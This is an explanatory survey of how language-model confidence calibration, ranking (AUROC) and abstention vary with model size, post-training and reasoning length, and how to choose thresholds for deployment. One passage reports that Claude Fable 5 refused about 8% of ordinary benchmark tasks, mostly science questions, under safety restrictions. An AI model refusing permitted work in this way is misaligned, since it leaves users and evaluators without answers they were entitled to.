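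Low accuracy explains the result for the smallest models but not for the larger ones. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B answered about a quarter of the ARC questions correctly, roughly the same as random guessing, so an AUROC near 0.5 is expected. Gemma 3 12B answered most of the questions correctly, but its stated confidence still did not show which of its answers were wrong.

Differences in method may explain why Tao and colleagues saw a more consistent improvement than Shen did. Their models reasoned before answering, whereas Shen's gave an answer letter and a confidence figure in one short line. Shen also used quantized models, which store their parameters at lower precision. Quantization is less likely to matter, because it usually changed Tao and colleagues' results by no more than 5%.

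### Coverage at a fixed risk

A larger model can answer many more questions at the same error rate even if its confidence scores are no better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues found this in twelve models that answer questions about images (*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). The models came from two generations each of InternVL and Qwen-VL, with three sizes per generation, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The answers ranged from a single letter to several sentences.

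Averaged over three confidence scores, the models' AUROCs ranged only from 0.67 to 0.75. Coverage varied far more. With the error rate kept to 20%, the worst model could answer 20% of the questions and the best could answer 61%. Coverage rose from 44% to 58% between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, and from 28% to 44% between the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

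Seifi and colleagues attribute most of this variation to accuracy, which ranged from 48.0% to 70.7%. They calculate the coverage of a perfect ranker, which would accept every right answer and then add wrong ones until these made up 20% of the accepted answers. For a model with accuracy *a*, that coverage would be *a*/0.8, or 60% for the least accurate model and 88% for the most accurate.

Accuracy matters even more when the ranking is imperfect. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.72. If no more than 20% of the answers given may be wrong, a model that is right half the time can answer only 14% of the questions. A model that is right 70% of the time can answer 65%, although its scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well.

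The choice of confidence score affected ranking more than the choice of model did, with average AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.74 across the methods tested. Seifi and colleagues therefore advise developers to seek a better score if they need better ranking, and a better model if they need more coverage. Ranking and coverage could both still improve considerably, since the best score reached 52% to 76% of the coverage that a perfect ranker would allow, depending on answer length.

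In *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give a case where ranking got worse while selective accuracy improved. They tested LLaVA, another family of models for images and text, on five sets of questions. They averaged selective accuracy over different abstention rates, so their measure resembles AURC except that higher is better. With a method called adaptive prediction sets, moving from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters lowered AUROC from 0.609 to 0.575 but raised average selective accuracy from 0.913 to 0.924.

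A second method also builds a set of plausible answers from the softmax outputs, but with it both figures rose between the same two models. The 34-billion-parameter model had the best figures with either method. The fall in AUROC therefore occurred with only one of the methods, and it didn't continue at the next size.

A fixed rule for accepting answers can also give different coverage in models of different sizes. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) accepted an answer if the model's written reasoning contained no hedging expressions, such as "maybe" or "not sure". They applied this rule to seven reasoning models, including two pairs from the same family.

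| Model | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.7% | 96.6% |

Coverage more than doubled with size in the Qwen3 pair but fell in the GPT-OSS pair. The difference in accuracy between the Qwen3 models is uncertain, because the rule accepted only 31 answers from the smaller one. Pandey and colleagues compiled a separate list of hedging expressions for each model, so some of the variation in coverage may reflect writing style or the contents of the list. The variation is also weak evidence of how well either model could rank all its answers.

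### Comparisons of unrelated models

Tao and colleagues found that, among 80 models, larger ones generally had lower ECE and higher AUROC. But the two metrics were only weakly correlated, and almost uncorrelated when confidence was measured from a model's wording. A model's calibration is therefore a poor guide to how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

High accuracy did not guarantee reliable confidence scores. Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4.1 were among the most accurate models, but their token probabilities had high ECE and low AUROC. Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode was about 15 percentage points less accurate than the leading models but had some of the best results on all three confidence scores. It is also much smaller than Llama-3.1-405B, so training evidently made a large difference.

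The size of a model can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, with Qwen3-32B, which uses all 32 billion. The mixture-of-experts model had better calibration and ranking when the judge scored its wording. One pair of models can't show whether total or active parameters matter more.

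Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, also found little relationship between calibration and ranking. They studied nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on problems that require written reasoning. Their method starts from the final answer and finds the few reasoning tokens that mattered most, using attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model drew on each earlier token. It then estimates the answer's probability, allowing for likely alternatives to those tokens.

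Across the nine models, the correlation between ECE and AUROC averaged −0.147 over three sets of problems, so better calibration went with slightly better ranking. With nine models, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The result is consistent with no relationship, but also with a moderate one.

Li and colleagues also report that more accurate models had higher ECE, with an average correlation of 0.76. This seems to contradict the improvement that Shen and Tao and colleagues found. The results differ at least partly because Li and colleagues discarded answers until each model had equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Like the reweighting discussed earlier, this makes accurate models look overconfident, but it should leave AUROC unchanged on average.

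Cacioli's *Atlas* compares stated confidence in 33 more recent models on MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 95.1%, and AUROC from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The table leaves out one family with a single model.

| Family | Models | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 0.777 | 0.708 to 0.806 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.740 | 0.716 to 0.769 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0.695 | 0.582 to 0.800 |
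| Google Gemini | 7 | 0.693 | 0.623 to 0.765 |
| Qwen | 4 | 0.669 | 0.621 to 0.745 |
| Google Gemma | 5 | 0.573 | 0.498 to 0.771 |

These overall figures are fairly reproducible. When Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves, the models' AUROCs on the two halves had a correlation of 0.868. But timeouts ended twelve runs early, so not every model answered all 1,500 questions.

Models with the same accuracy could differ in how well they ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were both right 95.1% of the time, but their AUROCs were 0.806 and 0.731. Among OpenAI's models, AUROC rose from 0.582 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.651 for GPT-5.4 mini, but was 0.649 for the full GPT-5.4. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these three models, but their names suggest they increase in that order. The open-weight GPT-oss-20B reached 0.793.

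The Opus series shows a similar plateau. AUROC rose from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, as described earlier, then stayed about the same in the next two models while accuracy continued to improve. These are changes between generations, and no one outside Anthropic can say how much of them is due to size.

Highly accurate models also make too few errors for precise comparisons. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, five OpenAI models read invented patient descriptions and decided whether the symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to cognitive problems caused by depression. The 36 cases with a correct answer each appeared in three versions of the prompt, giving 108 answers per model.

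| Model | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

AUROC does not rise steadily with accuracy or from older to newer models. But most of the values are based on only a few errors, and the answers are not fully independent because each case is repeated in three prompts. The difference between GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC and GPT-4.1-nano's higher one could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-nano's low AUROC is more credible because that model made 31 errors.

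GPT-5.5's answers were all correct, but its average confidence was only 78.6%, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.214. GPT-4.1-nano was almost equally confident, at 78.4%, but made a few mistakes and had a lower ECE of 0.151. Both models were underconfident, and GPT-5.5 was worse calibrated because its accuracy exceeded its confidence by more.

### The choice of score and task

The effect of model size on ranking depends on how confidence is measured. Seifi and colleagues found that ranking clearly improved with size only for P(True). They used a simpler version of P(True) than Kadavath and colleagues did, showing the model only the answer it had to judge. Ranking hardly changed for kernel language entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, and for maximum token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was at its least certain token.

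| Score | AUROC at 2B | AUROC at 7B to 8B | AUROC at 26B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Larger models rank their answers better than smaller ones when the ranking uses P(True), but not when it uses sampled answers. P(True) requires the model to check a finished answer, and larger models may be better at checking. Sampling already worked well in small models, so it had less room to improve.

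For long answers, the largest models' AUROC was 0.76 with P(True) and 0.72 with kernel language entropy. P(True) also took less computation, with two passes through the model instead of eleven. A developer who moves from a small model to a large one may therefore also want to change which confidence score they use.

Stated confidence did not improve in the same way. Across the twelve models, 80.7% of the readable confidence figures were the maximum possible, whether or not the answer was right. The software could not find a usable figure in 9.6% of responses. Both problems persisted in the larger models.

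Li and colleagues found that the probability of the whole response ranked answers to mathematics problems better than the average token probability did, because wrong answers tended to be longer and every additional token lowers the total probability. This advantage shrank where right and wrong answers had similar lengths. If a larger model writes shorter wrong answers, the AUROC of its whole-response probability could fall even though the model can detect its mistakes at least as well.

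Cacioli's results suggest that how models are asked to express confidence also matters. In a separate test of 524 questions, 20 of the *Atlas* models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. A model's AUROC on this test did not correlate with its AUROC for stated confidence on MMLU. The 1-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 made informative choices, although their stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The two tests used different questions, which could also explain these results.

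Some studies of model size measure only a model's uncertainty, without comparing it with accuracy. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods of estimating uncertainty on models that included the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They found that larger models had lower uncertainty, which they describe as an empirical scaling law. This finding doesn't show whether larger models are better calibrated or better at assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones.

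How much correction a model needs also depends on the task. The best temperature Shen found for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC, which barely changes the scores, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which moves them strongly towards 0.5. For Gemma 3 4B, the best temperatures were 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA. A developer who tested only on ARC would think that Qwen2.5-7B needed no recalibration.

Researchers disagree about which subjects are hardest for ranking. Tao and colleagues found that AUROC was more than 10% higher on mathematics, biology, health and physics than on law, philosophy, history and psychology. In the *Atlas*, average AUROC was highest in applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (0.750), and lowest in natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655).

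Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts. The models that Tao and colleagues tested reasoned briefly before answering, while Cacioli prompted models to answer first and gave no instruction to reason. Reasoning first might reveal a difficulty in a calculation that a model would otherwise miss, but it is less likely to help with an obscure historical fact. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also group subjects differently, since Tao and colleagues count health as a reasoning subject and Cacioli counts medicine as a professional one.

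### The newest models

Factual benchmarks provide information about abstention in the most capable recent models, but little about their calibration. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, so a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, and declining leaves it unchanged.

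When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark appeared, the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

Roughly how often a model gave wrong answers can be calculated from its score and accuracy. The table combines the autumn figures for Claude Fable 5.1 with figures for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 from an earlier 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The last three columns are calculated, and rounding can shift them by a point or two.

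| Model | Right | Score | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 37 | 24% | 15% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | 26% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude Fable 5 but appears to have declined fewer, so its score was the same. About a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. Most of its score came from knowledge. If it had answered the questions it declined and got them all wrong, it would still have scored 34 (67 minus 33), so declining added only about nine points.

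The leaderboard's ranking is very different for hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate works out to roughly 73%, or 24 out of 33. Accuracy and hallucination rate also had different leaders on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, where GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

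A small model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question, and a model that declined them all would have a rate of zero. The rate also becomes harder to keep low as accuracy rises, if the model assigns high confidence to its remaining wrong answers. The rate is useful for checking whether a model declines questions it can't answer, but it can't establish that a 1-billion-parameter model is the more useful abstaining system.

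Safety restrictions complicate the comparison further. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's wider set of ten tests, mostly science questions, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The published scores include the weaker model's answers. Another testing company, Vals AI, published one set of results that included such answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A refusal under a safety policy is not evidence that a model had low confidence in its answer, so evaluators should count it separately from abstention due to uncertainty.

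*AA-Omniscience* also gives only one operating point for each model, which is not enough to calculate AUROC or ECE. The leaderboard plots results against size only for open-weight models, so it can't show how size affected abstention in the leading commercial ones.

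## How post-training and longer reasoning change the picture

Most comparisons of model size use released models, which also differ in post-training and reasoning compute. Developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then post-train it to make it useful to people. In post-training, the model typically imitates example responses to instructions, then learns from people's preferences between responses, and finally is rewarded for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Reasoning compute is the computation a model does while answering, which depends mainly on how much it writes before the final answer.

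These differences can outweigh a large difference in size. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B was 76.6% accurate when it reasoned at length, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.783. Qwen3-32B, with eight times as many parameters, reached only 69.7% and 0.689 without its reasoning mode. Comparing these two results by size alone would suggest that both accuracy and ranking get worse as models grow.

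### Before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 test of GPT-4 on part of MMLU. The probabilities for the answer options had an ECE of 0.007 in the base model and 0.074 in the post-trained model. OpenAI counted all four options for each question, not only the one the model chose, so these figures aren't comparable with most other published ones. They also don't show whether the ranking of answers by confidence changed.

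Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. They compared Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions and wrote that post-training lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all three of their confidence scores. Their full results support this for stated confidence but not for token probabilities. Two of the six pairs show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | AUROC, stated | ECE, token probability | AUROC, token probability |
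|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 52.6% | 0.403 | 0.643 | 0.324 | 0.573 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.691 | 0.418 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 59.3% | 0.335 | 0.624 | 0.270 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.704 | 0.292 | 0.700 |

With token probabilities, ECE rose in all six pairs and AUROC rose in five. The 4-billion-parameter pair is the clearest case because its accuracy hardly changed. Assuming both versions were overconfident in every bin, average token confidence rose from about 85% to 95%. The GPT-4 and Qwen3 results therefore agree when confidence comes from token probabilities, and the choice of confidence score explains much of the apparent contradiction.

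Newer work on other models also finds that calibration gets worse after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Presenting the questions to the tuned models in their usual chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly explains this by showing that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

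Calibration also depends on the training method. Pretraining and imitation both minimize log loss, which is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Preference training has a different objective. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one that had gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, was significantly miscalibrated. The base version and the one trained only by imitation were better calibrated. Among base models, calibration depended little on size, and even models with 1 billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

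*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that imitation training can still significantly degrade calibration, and that label smoothing reduced calibration error for every model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a related weakness. Instruction tuning made models worse at choosing options with the probabilities they were asked to use. These included a Mistral model whose developer described only imitation training, so the weakness also appears without preference training.

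### Does preference training squeeze confidence together?

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, suggests that post-training might damage calibration more than ranking because preference training squeezes token entropy into a narrow range, whether or not the answer is right, but preserves some of the order. Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. As a confidence score on 790 TruthfulQA questions, it had an ECE of 0.182 and an AUROC of 0.599. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.021.

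Compressing the confidence scores in this way would have the effect Liu describes. If each confidence *c* in the earlier ten-answer example becomes 0.9 + 0.1*c*, all the scores lie between 0.95 and 1. AUROC stays at 0.83, but ECE over two groups of five rises from 0.16 to 0.38. Recalibration could reverse this increase.

Liu gives some direct evidence that preference training narrows the spread of entropy. Across three versions of Mistral-7B, the standard deviation of entropy was 0.312 for the base model, 0.302 after imitation training and 0.179 after DPO. But the ECE and AUROC apparently come from a different model, Qwen3-14B. Liu gives neither figure for its base version, so it is impossible to tell whether preference training caused the poor calibration or how well it preserved the ranking of answers by confidence.

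Entropy is not a probability, so its ECE depends on how the evaluator converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. Another summary of the same entropies, the share of tokens with above-median entropy, had an ECE of 0.126, so some of the raw error may come from the conversion rather than from training.

The recalibrated score is less useful than its ECE of 0.021 suggests. A language model judge marked 54.6% of the answers right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.546 would produce a Brier score of 0.248. Platt scaling lowered Liu's Brier score from 0.285 to 0.247, which is almost the same as that constant confidence would achieve. It corrected the level of confidence, but the score still did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

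The clearest evidence that training can squeeze confidence scores into a narrow range comes from another kind of training, which rewards the model for correct answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improved, but the model became overconfident even in its wrong answers.

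Liu's squeezing explanation fits the higher confidence in Tao and colleagues' Qwen3 comparison, but not the better ranking of answers. A pure squeeze leaves AUROC unchanged, whereas the AUROC of token probabilities rose from 0.595 to 0.700 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Post-training must therefore also have changed which answers received higher confidence.

When confidence is measured by agreement between samples, squeezing the scores together can erase their order completely. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped similar answers. All ten fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the Qwen3-14B base model and on 28.5% for the post-trained version. These questions all have the same agreement score, so the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones among them.

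The size of this effect depends on the training recipe and answer length. The share of questions with a single group rose from 0% to 4.0% in one series of models trained with DPO, but only to 0.5% in another, Tülu 3. In a test of 50 questions with Qwen3-14B, raising the limit on answer length from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the share from 32% to 8%.

How well these measures work also depends on the task. For Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, where the model reasons briefly and picks an option, Tao and colleagues found that agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.700 for token probability. On TruthfulQA, Liu's measures of agreement had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.59, no better than token entropy. Token entropy did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.724, but response length alone reached 0.849 because wrong solutions tended to be longer.

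### Longer reasoning on answerable questions

Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off, so the same model can be tested with and without reasoning. The table shows averages of the results Tao and colleagues report for eight model sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 56.0% to 76.6% with reasoning.

| Confidence score | ECE, off | ECE, on | AUROC, off | AUROC, on |
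|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.350 | 0.134 | 0.655 | 0.781 |
| Stated confidence | 0.350 | 0.166 | 0.671 | 0.726 |
| Judged wording | 0.277 | 0.133 | 0.741 | 0.767 |

Tao and colleagues describe the gains in calibration across all the models they tested as marked and the gains in ranking as modest. Among the Qwen3 models, ranking by stated confidence and by wording improved modestly, while ranking by token probability improved substantially.

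They also conclude that reasoning improves uncertainty estimates "without needing higher accuracy", which these results don't show. Accuracy rose at every size, by 20 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter model, whose ECE fell from 0.292 to 0.090. If that model was overconfident in every bin, its average token confidence was about 92% both with and without reasoning, so its ECE fell because accuracy rose toward that level. The higher AUROC is better evidence that the scores became more informative.

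Missing answers may exaggerate these gains. Tao and colleagues dropped responses from which they could not extract an answer and a confidence score, 17% on average. Reasoning models often ran out of tokens before finishing, probably more often on hard questions. Qwen3-235B's accuracy in reasoning mode is 67% in the paper's text but 88.0% in its full results. The two figures would be consistent if about a quarter of the model's responses were unusable and were counted as wrong in the lower figure, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

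Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) varied the amount of reasoning directly in *Is That Your Final Answer?*. They tested two models with 32 billion parameters, s1-32B and DeepSeek's R1-32B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Each model had to reason for a set number of tokens, from 500 to 8,000. If it tried to stop early, the researchers added the word "Wait", and at the limit they made it answer. They used the probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score, with thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.95.

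With a confidence threshold of 0, the models answered every question, and accuracy rose with the reasoning budget. With a threshold of 0.95, they answered few questions at small budgets but got nearly all of those right. At larger budgets they answered more questions, sometimes with lower accuracy.

That fall in accuracy need not mean that the system got worse. Suppose a model's confidence passes the threshold on three questions with a short reasoning budget, and it gets all three right. With a long budget, its confidence passes on 15 questions, and it gets 13 right. Selective risk rises from 0% to 13%, but the user has ten more right answers. A fair comparison would adjust the threshold so that both budgets have the same coverage.

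Jurayj and colleagues also scored the models as *AA-Omniscience* does, by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. R1-32B and s1-32B improved at a similar rate with longer reasoning when they answered every question. With a threshold of 0.95, R1-32B scored much higher than s1-32B at large reasoning budgets. Two models of the same size and similar accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how well they abstain.

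The study found that R1-32B's confidence in its right answers rose with the budget. This is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show that confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, because confidence in wrong answers could rise too. The study also used only thirty problems, so each one changes accuracy at full coverage by more than three percentage points.

*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that confidence averaged over the reasoning had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.50 on problems that models solved less than 20% of the time. Correct reasoning tended to begin with lower confidence and end with relatively higher confidence, and a score that penalized early confidence raised AUROC to 0.61 or 0.62. These results don't conflict with those of Jurayj and colleagues, who measured confidence only in the final answer, but they suggest that an average over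 a long response may not work as well.

Longer reasoning can also raise a model's confidence in wrong intermediate hypotheses and so impair calibration, according to evidence cited in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026). *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) studies when the benefit of further reasoning no longer justifies the extra computation.

Developers can train reasoning models directly for calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that this is necessary because rewarding correctness alone does not produce calibration. With such a reward, a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model states 10% or 99% confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes using proper scoring rules to reward calibration as well as correctness.

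This training works less well if nearly all the model's stated confidences start in a narrow range, because the model then tries few other values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added a preliminary stage that taught models to use a wider range, with confidence targets calculated from their own sampled answers. Calibration and discrimination improved across 16 benchmarks.

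### Questions that have no answer

Every AIME problem has a right answer, so a model that abstains on one is avoiding a possible mistake. Recognizing that a question can't be answered as asked is a different skill. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model that is excellent at spotting its own arithmetic mistakes could still make up a weight.

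*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions that lack necessary information, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. The main metric is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, either by saying it doesn't know or by pointing out what is missing. A second language model identifies the abstentions, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

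Size made almost no difference to average abstention recall among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, but reasoning training lowered it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training emphasizes.

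Post-training changed Tülu 3's abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer. Imitation and preference training improved recall on most kinds of unanswerable question, but not on those with missing context. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced recall. Giving s1 more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall either failed to improve or fell, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

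The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that a reasoning model's internal state contains information about whether a problem is solvable, even when the model fails to abstain. Low recall therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a usable signal. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without much loss of precision.

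*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models still abstained less successfully than their instruction-tuned counterparts and reasoned at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. As its title indicates, rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows why evaluators should distinguish between declining unanswerable questions and declining answerable ones the model would get wrong. It trained a model to write "I don't know" and tested it on 8,220 *AbstentionBench* prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable. The benchmark only labels questions as answerable or unanswerable, so it counts declining any answerable question as needless abstention. If the model would have got the question wrong, selective prediction would count this as a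 mistake avoided.

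## Choosing the metric and the threshold for a deployment

The right metric depends on how the model's confidence will be used. A hospital's system might act alone on some scans and pass the rest to a radiologist, while a car's planning software has to use every confidence score it receives. Galil and colleagues also think the application should determine the metric, and they recommend looking at several metrics when there is no particular application.

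| Setting | Main metric | Companion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error rate must stay below a limit | Coverage at that risk | Number of accepted answers and errors in the test | Every candidate must meet the limit, so the best one answers most |
| Reviewers can handle a set share of cases | Risk at the remaining coverage | Reviewers' own error rate | The workload is the same, so the best system leaves the fewest mistakes |
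| Errors and abstentions have known costs | Average cost per case | Coverage | A low error rate may come from declining too much |
| Nobody has chosen a threshold yet | The whole risk–coverage curve, with AURC as a summary | Accuracy and AUROC | Curves can cross, and AURC can improve through accuracy alone |
| A developer is comparing confidence scores for one model | AUROC | Risk at the likely coverage | The answers stay the same, so only their order matters |
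| A planner or a person uses every probability | ECE and the Brier score | Reliability diagram for each important group | Nobody can decline a case, so the numbers must be both accurate and informative |

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives an example of a fixed review workload. Its model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong. If reviewers checked the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence, they would see 243 answers, of which 64, or about one in four, would need correcting. The other 975 answers would still contain 25 errors, an error rate of 2.6%.

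A fixed staff workload can also call for a different ranking of cases. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* describes models that predict which students will withdraw from a course. If a model gives a student a 95% chance of withdrawing, it is confident, so selective prediction would leave the case to the system, even though a tutor should call that student first. The operator should rank cases by predicted risk when staff help people at risk, whereas ranking by confidence suits staff who check doubtful predictions.

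Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a model when a doctor will read its stated confidence. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* tested models on medical questions. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 series, larger models were better calibrated.

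Calibration is a poor guide to which model will abstain well. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two very overconfident language models. Temperature scaling removed most of their calibration error, but declining doubtful questions helped substantially only with the more accurate model.

### What happens to a declined case

Coverage and selective risk describe only the cases that the system accepts. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on software agents in businesses, points out that an abstention rate cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it does not measure what happens to the declined cases.

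The burden of an abstention can differ between hospitals. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports that giving up 1.8 percentage points of coverage lowered the error rate on the remaining scans by 1.16 points. This improvement requires almost no extra work if a radiologist would have read the declined scans anyway, but it may not be worth it if each declined patient needs a second scan.

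Reviewers also make mistakes. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* tested a system that refers doubtful cases to a human counsellor. With Qwen2.5-3B, the system reached 100% accuracy by referring 53.6% of the cases, but this figure assumes that counsellors are always right. If they were right 80% of the time, the same referral rate would give an accuracy of about 89% (46.4 + 0.8 × 53.6). The study therefore also tested counsellor accuracies of 90% and 80%.

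The other model in that study, Polyglot-Ko-5.8B, is nearly twice as large but referred at most 20.6% of the cases and improved much less. The two models come from different families, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it does show that the larger of two models won't always gain more from human review.

### Chow's cost rule

If the operator knows what errors and abstentions cost, a rule from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition gives the best threshold. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs *E* and an abstention costs *D*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is no more than *D*, which means

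*p* ≥ 1 − *D*/*E*.

If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error, the threshold is 0.9. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an average penalty of 0.5, so the system should give it. An answer with an 80% chance has an average penalty of 2, which is more than the penalty for abstaining, so the system should abstain.

The abstention cost has to include the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 and a review costs 1. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, abstaining costs 1.5 on average and the threshold drops to 0.85. If they are wrong 20% of the time, abstaining costs 3 and the threshold drops to 0.70, so the system should answer more cases itself.

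The rule applies to the true chance of being right. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time. The system gives them because 0.95 is above the threshold, and the average loss is 2 per answer, compared with 1 for abstaining.

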